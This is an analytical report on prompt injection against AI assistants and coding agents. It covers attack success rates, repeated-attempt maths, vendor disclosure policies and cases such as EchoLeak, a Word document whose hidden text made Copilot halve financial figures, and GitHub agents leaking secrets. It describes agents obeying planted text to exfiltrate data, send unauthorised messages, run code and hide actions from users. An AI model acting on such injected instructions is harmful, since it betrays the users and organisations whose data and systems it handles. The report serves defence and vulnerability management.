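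Detection and removal was the best compromise in this test. With it in place, attacks that directly told the agent what goal to pursue succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.1 per cent for attacks that misstated the current facts. A vendor that tested the defence only against the first kind of attack would overestimate how well it works.

The last row shows CaMeL, a design that stopped nearly all the attacks but completed fewer than one in seven ordinary tasks. Completing so few tasks also makes an agent hard to misuse. The test probably shows CaMeL at its worst, because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on outside content and wrote CaMeL's rules themselves. CaMeL could fail far fewer tasks in a product that rarely takes amounts or recipients from text written by strangers.

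### Success rates in system cards

Vendors publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reports those for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna.

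| Model and date of figures | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, at least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
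| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Direct injection by OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, August 2026 | Indirect injection | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The closest comparable figure for Google is Gemini 3 Pro's 16 per cent, which outside researchers measured using attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

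These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the vendors, because OpenAI's 3.77 per cent and Anthropic's 0.41 per cent come from different attackers, tasks and tools. Even Anthropic's two coding results are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 looks worse than the older Opus 4.6, but it may have faced stronger attacks. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in the company's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

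Tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In the competition, an attack usually counted only if the agent also concealed from the user what it had done. Zhang and colleagues counted the harmful action whether or not the agent mentioned it. Deep and colleagues counted even a short phrase from the system prompt as a leak. Some tests report the share of attempts that succeed, and others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

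The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are used. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.5 per cent over the whole competition and 2.5 per cent when successful attacks were rerun. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding rates were 8.5 and 45 per cent.

Such differences can lead people to opposite conclusions about the same model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external prompt injection benchmark. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had put this beneath a reassuring headline. Both may be right, since a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 placed between two earlier models.

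Zero successes in 200 independent attempts is still compatible with an attack success rate of around 1 per cent. Even an attack that worked 1.5 per cent of the time would fail all 200 attempts in about one in twenty such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that, for the company's alignment tests, an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

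### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

A success rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the success rate per attempt to 0.5 per cent lowers that chance to about 39 per cent. This is a real improvement, but an attacker can cancel it by trying about twice as often.

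The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. For Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, the formula overstates the danger. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, so with independent attempts the chance of at least one success would have reached 79 per cent after eight tries, but in Anthropic's test it took 200.

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a 1 per cent average comes from one scenario in a hundred where the attack always works and 99 where it never does. If an attacker picks a scenario at random and tries it 100 times, the chance of success is still 1 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Repeating nearly the same attack has a similar effect, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

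The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers choose their texts and learn from failure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixed emails made it send an unauthorised message in 0.67 per cent of cases. They then used the same model as an attacker, let it see the assistant's system prompt, and gave it up to 45 attempts per scenario. The attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent of the scenarios, where the formula would have predicted 26 per cent. Its first email was enough about three fifths of the time, so most of the gap came from the attacker being better informed, and only part came from learning.

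In the experiments by Deep and colleagues, the defences that broke did so suddenly, after long periods in which almost nothing leaked. None had been fully compromised after 250 attempts, so a vendor that stopped testing there could have concluded that they worked.

Attempts are also far from independent once an attacker has found a text that works. At least half of the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models in the competition worked again when the researchers reran them. OpenAI's bug bounty uses the same 50 per cent threshold for an injection to qualify. An attacker with such a text has about a one in two chance of success, even if attacks on the model succeed only 0.5 per cent of the time on average, and can send the same text to 100 employees of a company that uses the same assistant.

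### Whether a complete fix is possible

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an assistant might receive an email requesting payment of a travel refund, with a note that the head of department has approved it. The approval could be real or invented by an attacker, and the assistant has no way to check. Since everything it can observe is the same in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, q, in both.

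Suppose an assistant lacks the information to tell an attacker's instruction from an honest one, so it follows either with probability q. An attack then succeeds with probability q, and the assistant wrongly refuses an honest instruction with probability 1 − q. These two error rates always add up to 1, so better training can't lower their sum.

The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such worlds exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say this depends on what the assistant can verify. The assistant could tell the worlds apart by checking for a signed approval or looking at the finance system. They expect such checks will always leave gaps, because attackers can invent unlimited new claims and each check covers only some of them. This is a prediction about future agents and doesn't follow from the theorem.

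This argument differs from the one the NCSC and Schneier make about the missing boundary between instructions and data. Even a model that separated the two perfectly could treat a false statement about an approval as true. At a security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

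Vendors have said much the same. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the competition paper, which reports stronger robustness, "though not immunity", in the Claude and GPT models and calls for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model. These statements are believable partly because they are inconvenient for companies that sell agents. They also lower customers' expectations, so they shouldn't excuse a vendor from fixing a particular vulnerability when it can.

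A product can be safe enough even if its model sometimes follows injected instructions. Security engineers already accept this kind of risk elsewhere. Banks, for example, expect some customers to fall for fraud, so they limit the size of a single transfer. For agents, Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund dispute, the software could then take the refund amount from the order record, and nothing in the buyer's evidence could change it, even if that evidence convinced the model.

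This works less well for free text. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as the body of an email or a note explaining a decision, and no database holds the correct wording. It also fails where the authority arrives in a message, as with the travel refund. The assistant then has to ask somebody, which takes time and makes it less autonomous than the user wanted.

The risk that remains after a fix depends at least as much on how much damage a successful attack could do, and whether it could be undone, as on how often attacks succeed. A 1 per cent success rate may be tolerable for an assistant that can only write summaries, but it is much harder to defend for one that can empty a bank account.

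A limit is also only as reliable as whatever enforces it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that, without any deliberate attack, mixed an authorised internal task with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped completely, but GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12 per cent of scenarios. Software that held every outgoing message until the user approved it would not have depended on the model following that instruction, though the user would have had to approve harmless messages too.

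## Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

A vendor that receives a report of prompt injection must first decide whether to treat it as a vulnerability. If it does, its security team takes over, which may lead to a patch, an advisory and a payment to the researcher. If it doesn't, the researcher may get only a link to a feedback form.

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "prompt injection" to mean both the general tendency of language models to follow planted text and a specific attack on a product. The rest is about who should be responsible for a weakness that nobody knows how to remove completely.

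### Vulnerability, abuse risk and flaw

The definition with the most practical weight comes from the CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an exploitable instance of "one or more weaknesses in a Product", with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The rules also describe vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that permit "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Behaviour without any security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

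Google has a second category, "abuse risk", for problems that don't fit the traditional idea of a vulnerability. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines this as a feature that can cause "unexpected damage to a user or platform" when someone uses it "in an unexpected manner". Its example is a social network that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a huge database of users. In Google's view, a vulnerability needs a fix, but the feature behind an abuse risk is often worth keeping and needs protections against misuse at scale.

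"Flaw" is the broadest of the three terms. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses it for "any unexpected model behavior" that falls outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". A flaw need not involve an attacker or a security breach, so the term also covers problems such as bias against a group of users.

EchoLeak, in which one email could make Copilot send an organisation's data to a stranger, meets all three definitions. It broke confidentiality and violated the obvious, if unwritten, policy that outsiders may not read employees' files. It fits the wording of "abuse risk" because searching a mailbox is a useful feature that could cause unexpected damage, although Google's reviewers would probably class such a leak as a vulnerability. Microsoft also did not design Copilot to send documents to strangers.

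The definitions give different answers when nothing leaks, and each then depends on somebody's judgement. Deciding whether a model has gone outside its intended scope requires knowing that scope, which the vendor usually writes. A vendor could therefore keep problems from counting as flaws by describing its product narrowly. Cattell and colleagues propose adding common but unforeseen uses to the scope and having an independent panel settle disputes. The CVE Program's "implicit security policy" raises a similar question. The policy for a private mailbox is easy to guess, but it is much less clear whether users are supposed to be kept from reading a chatbot's system prompt.

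### How vendors describe these reports

Vendors have described prompt injection in at least six ways that suggest it is not a vulnerability. The labels below are shorthand, since vendors seldom use these exact words.

- Expected behaviour: in August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) stated that being able to insert text into a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability". It becomes one if the injected text substantially changes what the model does. Microsoft's later treatment of EchoLeak as a vulnerability is consistent with this.
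- By design: in October 2023, Google (2023) published criteria for reports about its AI products. They became part of its abuse programme, which covers risks that Google calls "often inherent to product features". Google changed this arrangement two years later.
- Known issue: Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which contain the 2023 criteria, rule out rewards for "issues that we already know about". This is reasonable for a second report of the same leak, but would exclude almost everything if it meant the general tendency to follow planted text.
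- Outside the threat model (the set of attacks that a product is supposed to withstand): in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) excluded model "behavior or content", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, from its policy on CVE identifiers. Its bug bounty does accept injections that work at least half the time.
- Social engineering: in December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web. It still shut down the internal service behind the ChatGPT channel in 2026, so the comparison did not stop it from closing a route.
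- User responsibility: in August 2026, Atlassian responded to RovoBlast partly by advising customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. It was also working on protective controls, and is not known to have withdrawn the advice.

OpenAI's policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality of data, but excludes problems of model behaviour. This exclusion is hard to apply to an indirect injection that leaks a mailbox, because the injection is both. OpenAI's examples of excluded behaviour don't include prompt injection, so the sensible reading is that the policy covers such a leak, but a reviewer who thinks of injection as a kind of jailbreak could easily reject it.

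Google's position has changed the most. Its 2023 criteria accepted injections that the victim could not see and that altered the victim's account or property, as well as injections into tools whose answers decide something that directly affects the victim. In October 2025 Google replaced these criteria with a dedicated AI programme, which has a single reward table for abuse and security issues. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, though Google still encourages people to report them. But TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injections among the vulnerabilities the programme covers.

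Both reports are probably describing the same rule. The programme's most serious category is for attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", and it also covers data exfiltration. Under that rule, an injection would qualify because of its effect on a victim, but not if it only changed what the model writes. Google's staff admitted that the scope of the old rewards "wasn't always clear", and a researcher who read only one of these articles could still misunderstand what qualifies.

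### Injection as a delivery route

In 2025 the bug hunter Joseph Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that security people, himself included, had been misidentifying the vulnerability. He thinks that around 95 per cent of the time, the vulnerability is what the product lets a model do after an injection.

His main examples involve an assistant that reads email. In the first, the application automatically loads an image from an address the model wrote, and the request for the image carries private data. In the second, the assistant emails the data out, and in the third, it fetches a web page and leaks the data in the request. All three begin with an injection, but each has a different fix. The vendor could load outside images only from trusted addresses, require the user's approval before sending email, or let the assistant open only web addresses the user supplied.

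The argument has four premises:

1. Planted text will sometimes influence the model, whatever the vendor does.
2. It can do damage only through something else the product allows, such as sending mail without asking.
3. Ordinary software can control that other thing, however the model behaves.
4. The vulnerability is the thing whose repair would prevent the damage.

If these are right, the vulnerability is the uncontrolled ability, and the injection is just the attacker's way of reaching it.

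Few people in this dispute would reject the first premise, but "sometimes" covers a wide range. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on the weakest model succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the strongest. A vendor that chooses a poorly trained model has contributed to any leak that follows, even though a better model could also have been attacked successfully.

Thacker himself gives the best objection to the second premise. He imagines an assistant that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can plant text in the logs might make it ignore a real attack, and the vendor would have no outgoing message to block. A person could check every alert, but then the assistant would have no purpose. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is a vulnerability in its own right in such cases, which he puts at about 5 per cent.

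That figure is his impression rather than a count. It may be too low, because his main examples are all data thefts, which suit his argument best. The tests by Zhang and colleagues included many cases where the harm was in the agent's own text. Those cases suggest that harm without a separate, controllable action may be fairly common, though they are not a sample of real bug reports either.

The third premise fails when the customer bought the product for its dangerous ability, as with the agent that has to issue refunds. Thacker also proposes asking the user for approval, but this returns part of the work to the person who wanted to delegate it.

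The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Thacker's friend Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, compares the delivery-route view to saying that a hose carrying poisoned water into a garden is not the vulnerability. He disagrees with that view because not all vulnerabilities have patches. The CVE Program's rules likewise recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix is available. Blaming only the ability also seems odd. A mail program that sends whatever its owner writes, without a second confirmation, is not defective. The ability becomes dangerous when the product also contains a component that may follow strangers' instructions. The leak requires both, and calling the repairable one "the vulnerability" is a practical choice about what to fix.

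Treating the specific failure, rather than prompt injection, as the vulnerability is a good practical choice. Thacker complains that bug bounty programme managers close reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, although the bugs are different and need different fixes. He has a financial interest in this, since a duplicate usually earns nothing, but the CVE rules also recommend separate identifiers for vulnerabilities that a vendor can fix independently. For example, blocking data leaks through images doesn't stop an assistant from sending unauthorised email. Thacker advises researchers to name the specific failure, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", and vendors would probably handle reports better if researchers did.

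### The outcome as the test

Another approach considers the harm and ignores the cause. Security exists to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a leak of private mail harms the victim just as much whether a language model or a programming error caused it. On this view the leak is a vulnerability in either case, and a vendor can't deny this by blaming the model.

Existing practice is already close to this position. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The flaw allowed an attacker to extract the contents of a private issue (a project's internal report or task) "using prompt injection". Recording it did not require a general answer to whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. The CVE rules also forbid using the type of technology, including artificial intelligence, as the sole basis for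 deciding whether to assign an identifier.

The first premise, that security is about protecting those three things, is reasonable but incomplete, because the CVE definition requires a weakness in a product as well as a bad outcome. If a fraudster persuades an employee to email him a customer list, the loss of confidentiality is just as great, yet nobody would say the email program has a vulnerability. This is the strongest argument for the "social engineering" label, because the assistant, like the employee, has acted on a deceptive message.

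A scam email tricks an employee, who is not part of the email program, whereas prompt injection manipulates a model that is part of the assistant the vendor built, tested and sold. The vendor also decides what the model can access, which an email vendor can't do for an employee. So prompt injection may resemble a scam and still exploit a weakness in the product.

The second premise equates a leak caused by injection with one caused by a programming error, but the two may differ in reliability. Many conventional bugs work every time, while an injection might succeed once in 200 attempts. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a machine-learning model to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. They also allow that some failures are unacceptable even once. A leaked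 mailbox seems to be one of these, especially since an attacker can try again. A low success rate is more relevant to how serious the vulnerability is than to whether it exists.

Inferring a vulnerability from an attack's outcome also doesn't show where the fault lies. The same attack can be harmless against an assistant with no connected accounts and disastrous against one connected to a company's files. Microsoft's severity rating therefore depends on how the product uses the manipulated answer. An answer that only the attacker sees is out of scope, while one that other people see, or that decides something affecting them, rates higher. The outcome test helps vendors decide which reports deserve attention, but it doesn't identify what to repair. Thacker's approach does, so the two work better together.

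### A property that all language models share

A vendor might also reply that prompt injection can't be a defect of its product because every language model has it. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* gives this some support. It reproduces an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. The entry says that models "are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate" and often can't tell which ones are malicious. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* similarly argues that hostile prompts and other model failures look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition.

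The argument needs three premises: that all language models have the weakness, that a trait shared by all products of a kind can't be a defect in one of them, and that an assistant's weakness is simply its model's weakness.

Every model is susceptible to prompt injection, though CIRCL's entry puts this too strongly, since training has made some models much more resistant than others. A product can therefore be much more vulnerable than it needs to be, and a customer whose assistant follows injected instructions ten times as often as a competitor's still has reason to complain.

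The second premise conflicts with how security people treat other widespread weaknesses. SQL injection affected a large part of the web, but they never excused a site because the flaw was common. A defender of the premise could answer that those sites had a safe alternative in parameterised queries, and that language models have no equivalent. But the usual ideas about vulnerabilities don't require one. NIST (2022) quotes a definition under which dealing with a vulnerability may mean removing the affected functionality entirely. For an assistant, that could mean disabling email sending until the vendor has a safer design.

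The CVE rules cover products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality of another product, as an assistant uses a model. Each vulnerable implementation must get its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single identifier must cover them all if there is not. A vulnerability therefore can't be denied an identifier on the grounds that every product has it.

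The third premise is the weakest. The product built around a model supplies the private data, such as a mailbox, along with the text from strangers and the channel through which data can leak. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) record that the programme's AI working group located most problems in the applications of models, and the title of NVIDIA's paper also assigns identifiers to applications. NVIDIA's argument is therefore a much better defence of the provider of a bare model than of the vendor of a finished assistant. The two are often the same company, so it is easy to use a defence of the first as a defence of the second.

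The CVE definition could resolve much of this dispute because it distinguishes a weakness from an instance of it in a product. Prompt injection in general is a kind of weakness, and the Common Weakness Enumeration lists it as one. EchoLeak was an exploitable instance in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it was a vulnerability. Asking a vendor whether prompt injection is a vulnerability is therefore a poor question, because the vendor can truthfully say no even if its product has an exploitable instance that is leaking email.

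The distinction also affects what researchers should do with each new successful prompt injection. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), Michael Bargury questions whether they should report every one privately.

### Where the answers diverge

A leaked mailbox is easy to classify as a vulnerability, but a revealed system prompt is harder because the vendor may have wanted to keep it private, yet revealing it often harms nobody. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, including direct and indirect injections that exposed its system prompt. TecnetOne, a security company, reports that Microsoft rejected all four because they did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability. Microsoft's 2023 classification does include system prompt extraction, but bases its severity on how sensitive the contents are. Google's 2023 criteria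 accepted it only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for some of their products, so an outsider being able to read one does no damage in itself. If a system prompt contains a password, that is a real vulnerability, and the best fix is to remove the password. Thacker's argument works particularly well here because the mistake is putting a secret where the model can repeat it. An exposed but harmless prompt might still be a flaw in Cattell and colleagues' sense if the vendor designed the assistant to keep it private.

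#### A falsified report

The opposite difficulty arises when an attack does real harm without sending any data out. In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy described such an attack on Copilot in Word. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that hidden text in a document could make Copilot halve the figures in a financial report. Copilot also copied the hidden instructions into the finished file, where they could affect the next document written from it. Måløy had told Microsoft in March. Microsoft made two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

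A definition of vulnerability limited to data leaks would exclude this case, but the CVE definition covers it because changing somebody's figures damages integrity. It is also a vulnerability under the outcome test. Thacker's general rule is harder to apply, since Copilot is meant to write reports and there is no separate action to block. The vendor could close one route by removing hidden text before the model reads a document, but an injection can also be visible text in a long file that nobody reads closely. The case resembles the security-log example that Thacker treats as an exception.

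A false summary is a security matter only if somebody can cause it deliberately. Assistants also get figures wrong without an attacker's involvement. Microsoft's classification distinguishes finding an incorrect output from manipulating an input so that it consistently produces one. The distinction comes from a general rule on altered inputs, but it fits injected summaries well. Måløy's attacker could choose the error and pass it to a colleague who had never seen the original document.

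#### An approval nobody read

Many vendors ask the user to approve risky actions, and people approve things without reading them. Suppose an injected assistant asks to send a file to an unfamiliar address, which it shows clearly, and the user clicks "yes". A strict outcome test would count this as a vulnerability because the file leaked. Thacker's approach probably would not, because the vendor has added the control he recommends.

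It matters a great deal whether the control worked as promised. A GCVE record from August 2026 concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of components for building agents. A crafted prompt might get code to run without the human approval that the software was supposed to require, and Amazon treated this as a vulnerability to be fixed in a new version. This differs from the careless case, in which the person saw an accurate request and agreed to it.

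An approval screen falls between these cases if it is accurate but useless, for instance because it describes an action vaguely or appears fifty times a day. The CVE rules address a similar problem with detection tools that are known to be imperfect. Getting past such a tool is not normally a vulnerability, unless the tool's technique is "fundamentally ineffective". An approval step should fail by the same standard if no ordinary user could be expected to use it properly. The case for blaming the product is much weaker when a user ignores one clear warning, though the vendor might still choose to forbid the action.

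#### The Eurostar chatbot

On 22 December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners published a report on four problems in Eurostar's public chatbot. The chatbot's safety filter checked only the latest message in a conversation and trusted the earlier ones. An injection could extract the system prompt. The web page displayed the model's output without removing active code, and the service accepted conversation and message IDs without checking that they were valid.

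A critic who works on an open-source tool for testing language models replied that most of this was expected behaviour or advice on good engineering. He argued that a vulnerability requires an attack that crosses a security boundary and has a demonstrated impact. The report showed no access to another customer's data and no unauthorised booking or refund. Getting past the filter let a person steer the chatbot's answers in their own session, and the report showed the code on the web page running only for the person who put it there. He accepted that the unsafe display of output was a real, low-severity web bug, and agreed with the recommended fixes.

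The critic has a strong case about the system prompt and the filter. The chatbot had no private data or tools behind it, so an attacker had little to gain, and the problems barely count as vulnerabilities under either the delivery-route view or the outcome test. They could still count as flaws, since Eurostar presumably meant its filter to work.

His demand for demonstrated impact is harder to accept as a general rule. Under the CVE definition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, and the rules call for reasonable evidence rather than a completed attack. The researchers were not allowed to test whether one customer could reach another's conversation, so strictly requiring proof could penalize them for respecting that limit. But the unchecked identifiers were only a reason to suspect such access. Eurostar could test for it safely, and until it did, "possible vulnerability"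 was the fair description.

Pen Test Partners conceded that the problems were not very serious and worried more about what the chatbot might be able to do later. The weak filter could become important if Eurostar connects the chatbot to bookings and refunds. That is a good reason to repair the filter early, but whether a product has a vulnerability depends on what an attacker can do with the current version.

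## Identifiers, severity scores and public advisories

Vendors usually disclose a vulnerability in conventional software by publishing an advisory with a CVE identifier and a CVSS score. They often publish nothing about prompt injections in AI assistants, even after accepting them as vulnerabilities.

A lot of security work depends on a flaw having a CVE identifier. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explain that a typical scanner works out which version of a program a machine is running and looks up the CVE identifiers for that version. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries that have an identifier. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. A flaw without an identifier can therefore go unpatched even after the press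 has covered it.

The score helps a security team with hundreds of open items decide which to look at first. The advisory gives practical details, such as the affected versions, the version with the fix and what customers should do in the meantime.

### Hosted services and installed software

How much customers lose without identifiers, severity scores and public advisories depends on who installs the fix. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers were protected without doing anything. When customers run the software themselves, the vendor can only release a new version and hope they install it.

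Many coding agents fall between the two. Anthropic's Claude Code Action, for example, is a component that GitHub projects can call from their automated jobs. A project can request the newest version every time or stay on one version, which is called "pinning" it. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reproduces an advisory of 10 June 2026 about this component. A malicious configuration file in a proposed change could run code and expose the project's keys. Users who followed the newest version already had the fix, but those who had pinned an older one needed to update.

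Careful projects often deliberately pin a component, which means they use an exact earlier copy instead of updating automatically. The Hacker News (2026) describes another flaw in the Claude Code Action, which the researcher RyotaK reported in January. It could have let an attacker put malicious code into the action itself, and from there into the projects that download it. Pinning protects a project from a malicious update like this, but it also keeps the project on a vulnerable version until somebody learns that it needs updating.

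There is less reason to publish an advisory once the vendor has fixed a hosted service, but customers may still want to know when they were exposed so that they can search their logs or change passwords. The CVE Program's rules recommend disclosure and an identifier if a vulnerability could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. A vulnerability in a hosted service can meet either condition. The CVE Board considered holding a conference panel on "no-action CVEs" for cloud services. OpenAI's policy on identifiers covers both its own systems and the software it distributes.

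### Three agents on GitHub

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three coding agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him develop it. All three agents work on GitHub, where strangers can often open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on a public project. The agents read these submissions on machines that may hold the project's secrets, such as API keys for paid services and tokens that allow changes to the code.

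SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how planted text affected each agent. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities, ran commands and revealed credentials in its findings or in the job's log. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which does routine coding tasks, exposed its API key. GitHub's Copilot agent searched for secrets after reading instructions hidden from human readers. The attack on Copilot required a developer to assign it the malicious issue, but the other two attacks could start automatically. The attacks sent the stolen data out through GitHub itself.

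Some projects that used these agents were not exposed to attack by strangers. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that in some set-ups GitHub withholds secrets by default from pull requests from forks (other people's copies of a project).

#### How the vendors responded

All three vendors confirmed the findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and rated the flaw's severity 9.3. It raised the rating to 9.4 after learning that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and paid $100 in November. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the Copilot report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March. The Next Web describes the amount Google paid as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek reports that it was $1,337.

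None of the three had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier when The Next Web covered the case. GitHub told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions", but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

The fixes Guan described to SecurityWeek were narrow. Google added protective instructions to the system prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one of the tools the attack had used. Guan believes a modified attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. Users could have judged this risk if the vendors had told them what they had changed.

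Anthropic did update its documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. This gives new users fair warning, but people who installed the tool months earlier have little reason to reread the page. Its example configuration does not limit the tool to trusted pull requests, so users need a separate GitHub setting to do that. Warnings in documentation are also easy to miss. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's own example for the Claude Code Action used a setting that its documentation called risky, and that many projects copied it.

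Anthropic's example for the security reviewer uses the newest version, so projects that copied it would have received the fix automatically. The missing advisory mattered most to projects that had pinned an older version.

### Advisories since April 2026

OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces an advisory that Google published on 24 April for Gemini CLI and its GitHub component. The advisory credits two other researchers, Elad Meged and Dan Lisichkin, and covers two problems. Gemini CLI trusted a project's configuration files when it should not have. In one mode it also did not enforce detailed limits on which commands it could run, so a prompt injection might run arbitrary code. The update could break existing automated jobs, and Google told users to review their set-ups even if they received the new version automatically.

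The CVE identifier followed two months later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the configuration-file problem but not the prompt injection one. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) dates the identifier for the June flaw in the Claude Code Action to 16 July, five weeks after the advisory.

| Finding | Severity | Public notice | CVE identifier |
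|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | 9.4 | Warning in documentation | None known |
| Gemini CLI Action (Guan) | Not reported | None known | None known |
| Copilot agent (Guan) | Not reported | None known | None known |
| Gemini CLI (Meged and Lisichkin) | 10.0 | 24 April 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Claude Code Action, configuration file | 5.3 | 10 June 2026 | 16 July 2026 |

In August, researchers from Meged's company, Novee, presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. OpenAI hardened its own project and documented that a file its agent reads is an untrusted input. Other organisations with similar set-ups might still be vulnerable and would have to find that documentation themselves.

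These later notices do not appear to cover any of Guan's three findings, but they show that Google and Anthropic can identify affected versions and publish advisories for this kind of product.

### Whether every case should get an identifier

The Next Web argues that a stolen GitHub token does the same damage whether the thief used prompt injection or a conventional bug. The Hacker News reports a real case from February 2026, in which attackers planted an instruction in the title of an issue for Cline, a coding tool whose developers used Claude to sort incoming issues. The attackers stole a publishing token and released an unauthorised version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. That version only installed another, harmless AI agent, but the attackers could have shipped malware the same way.

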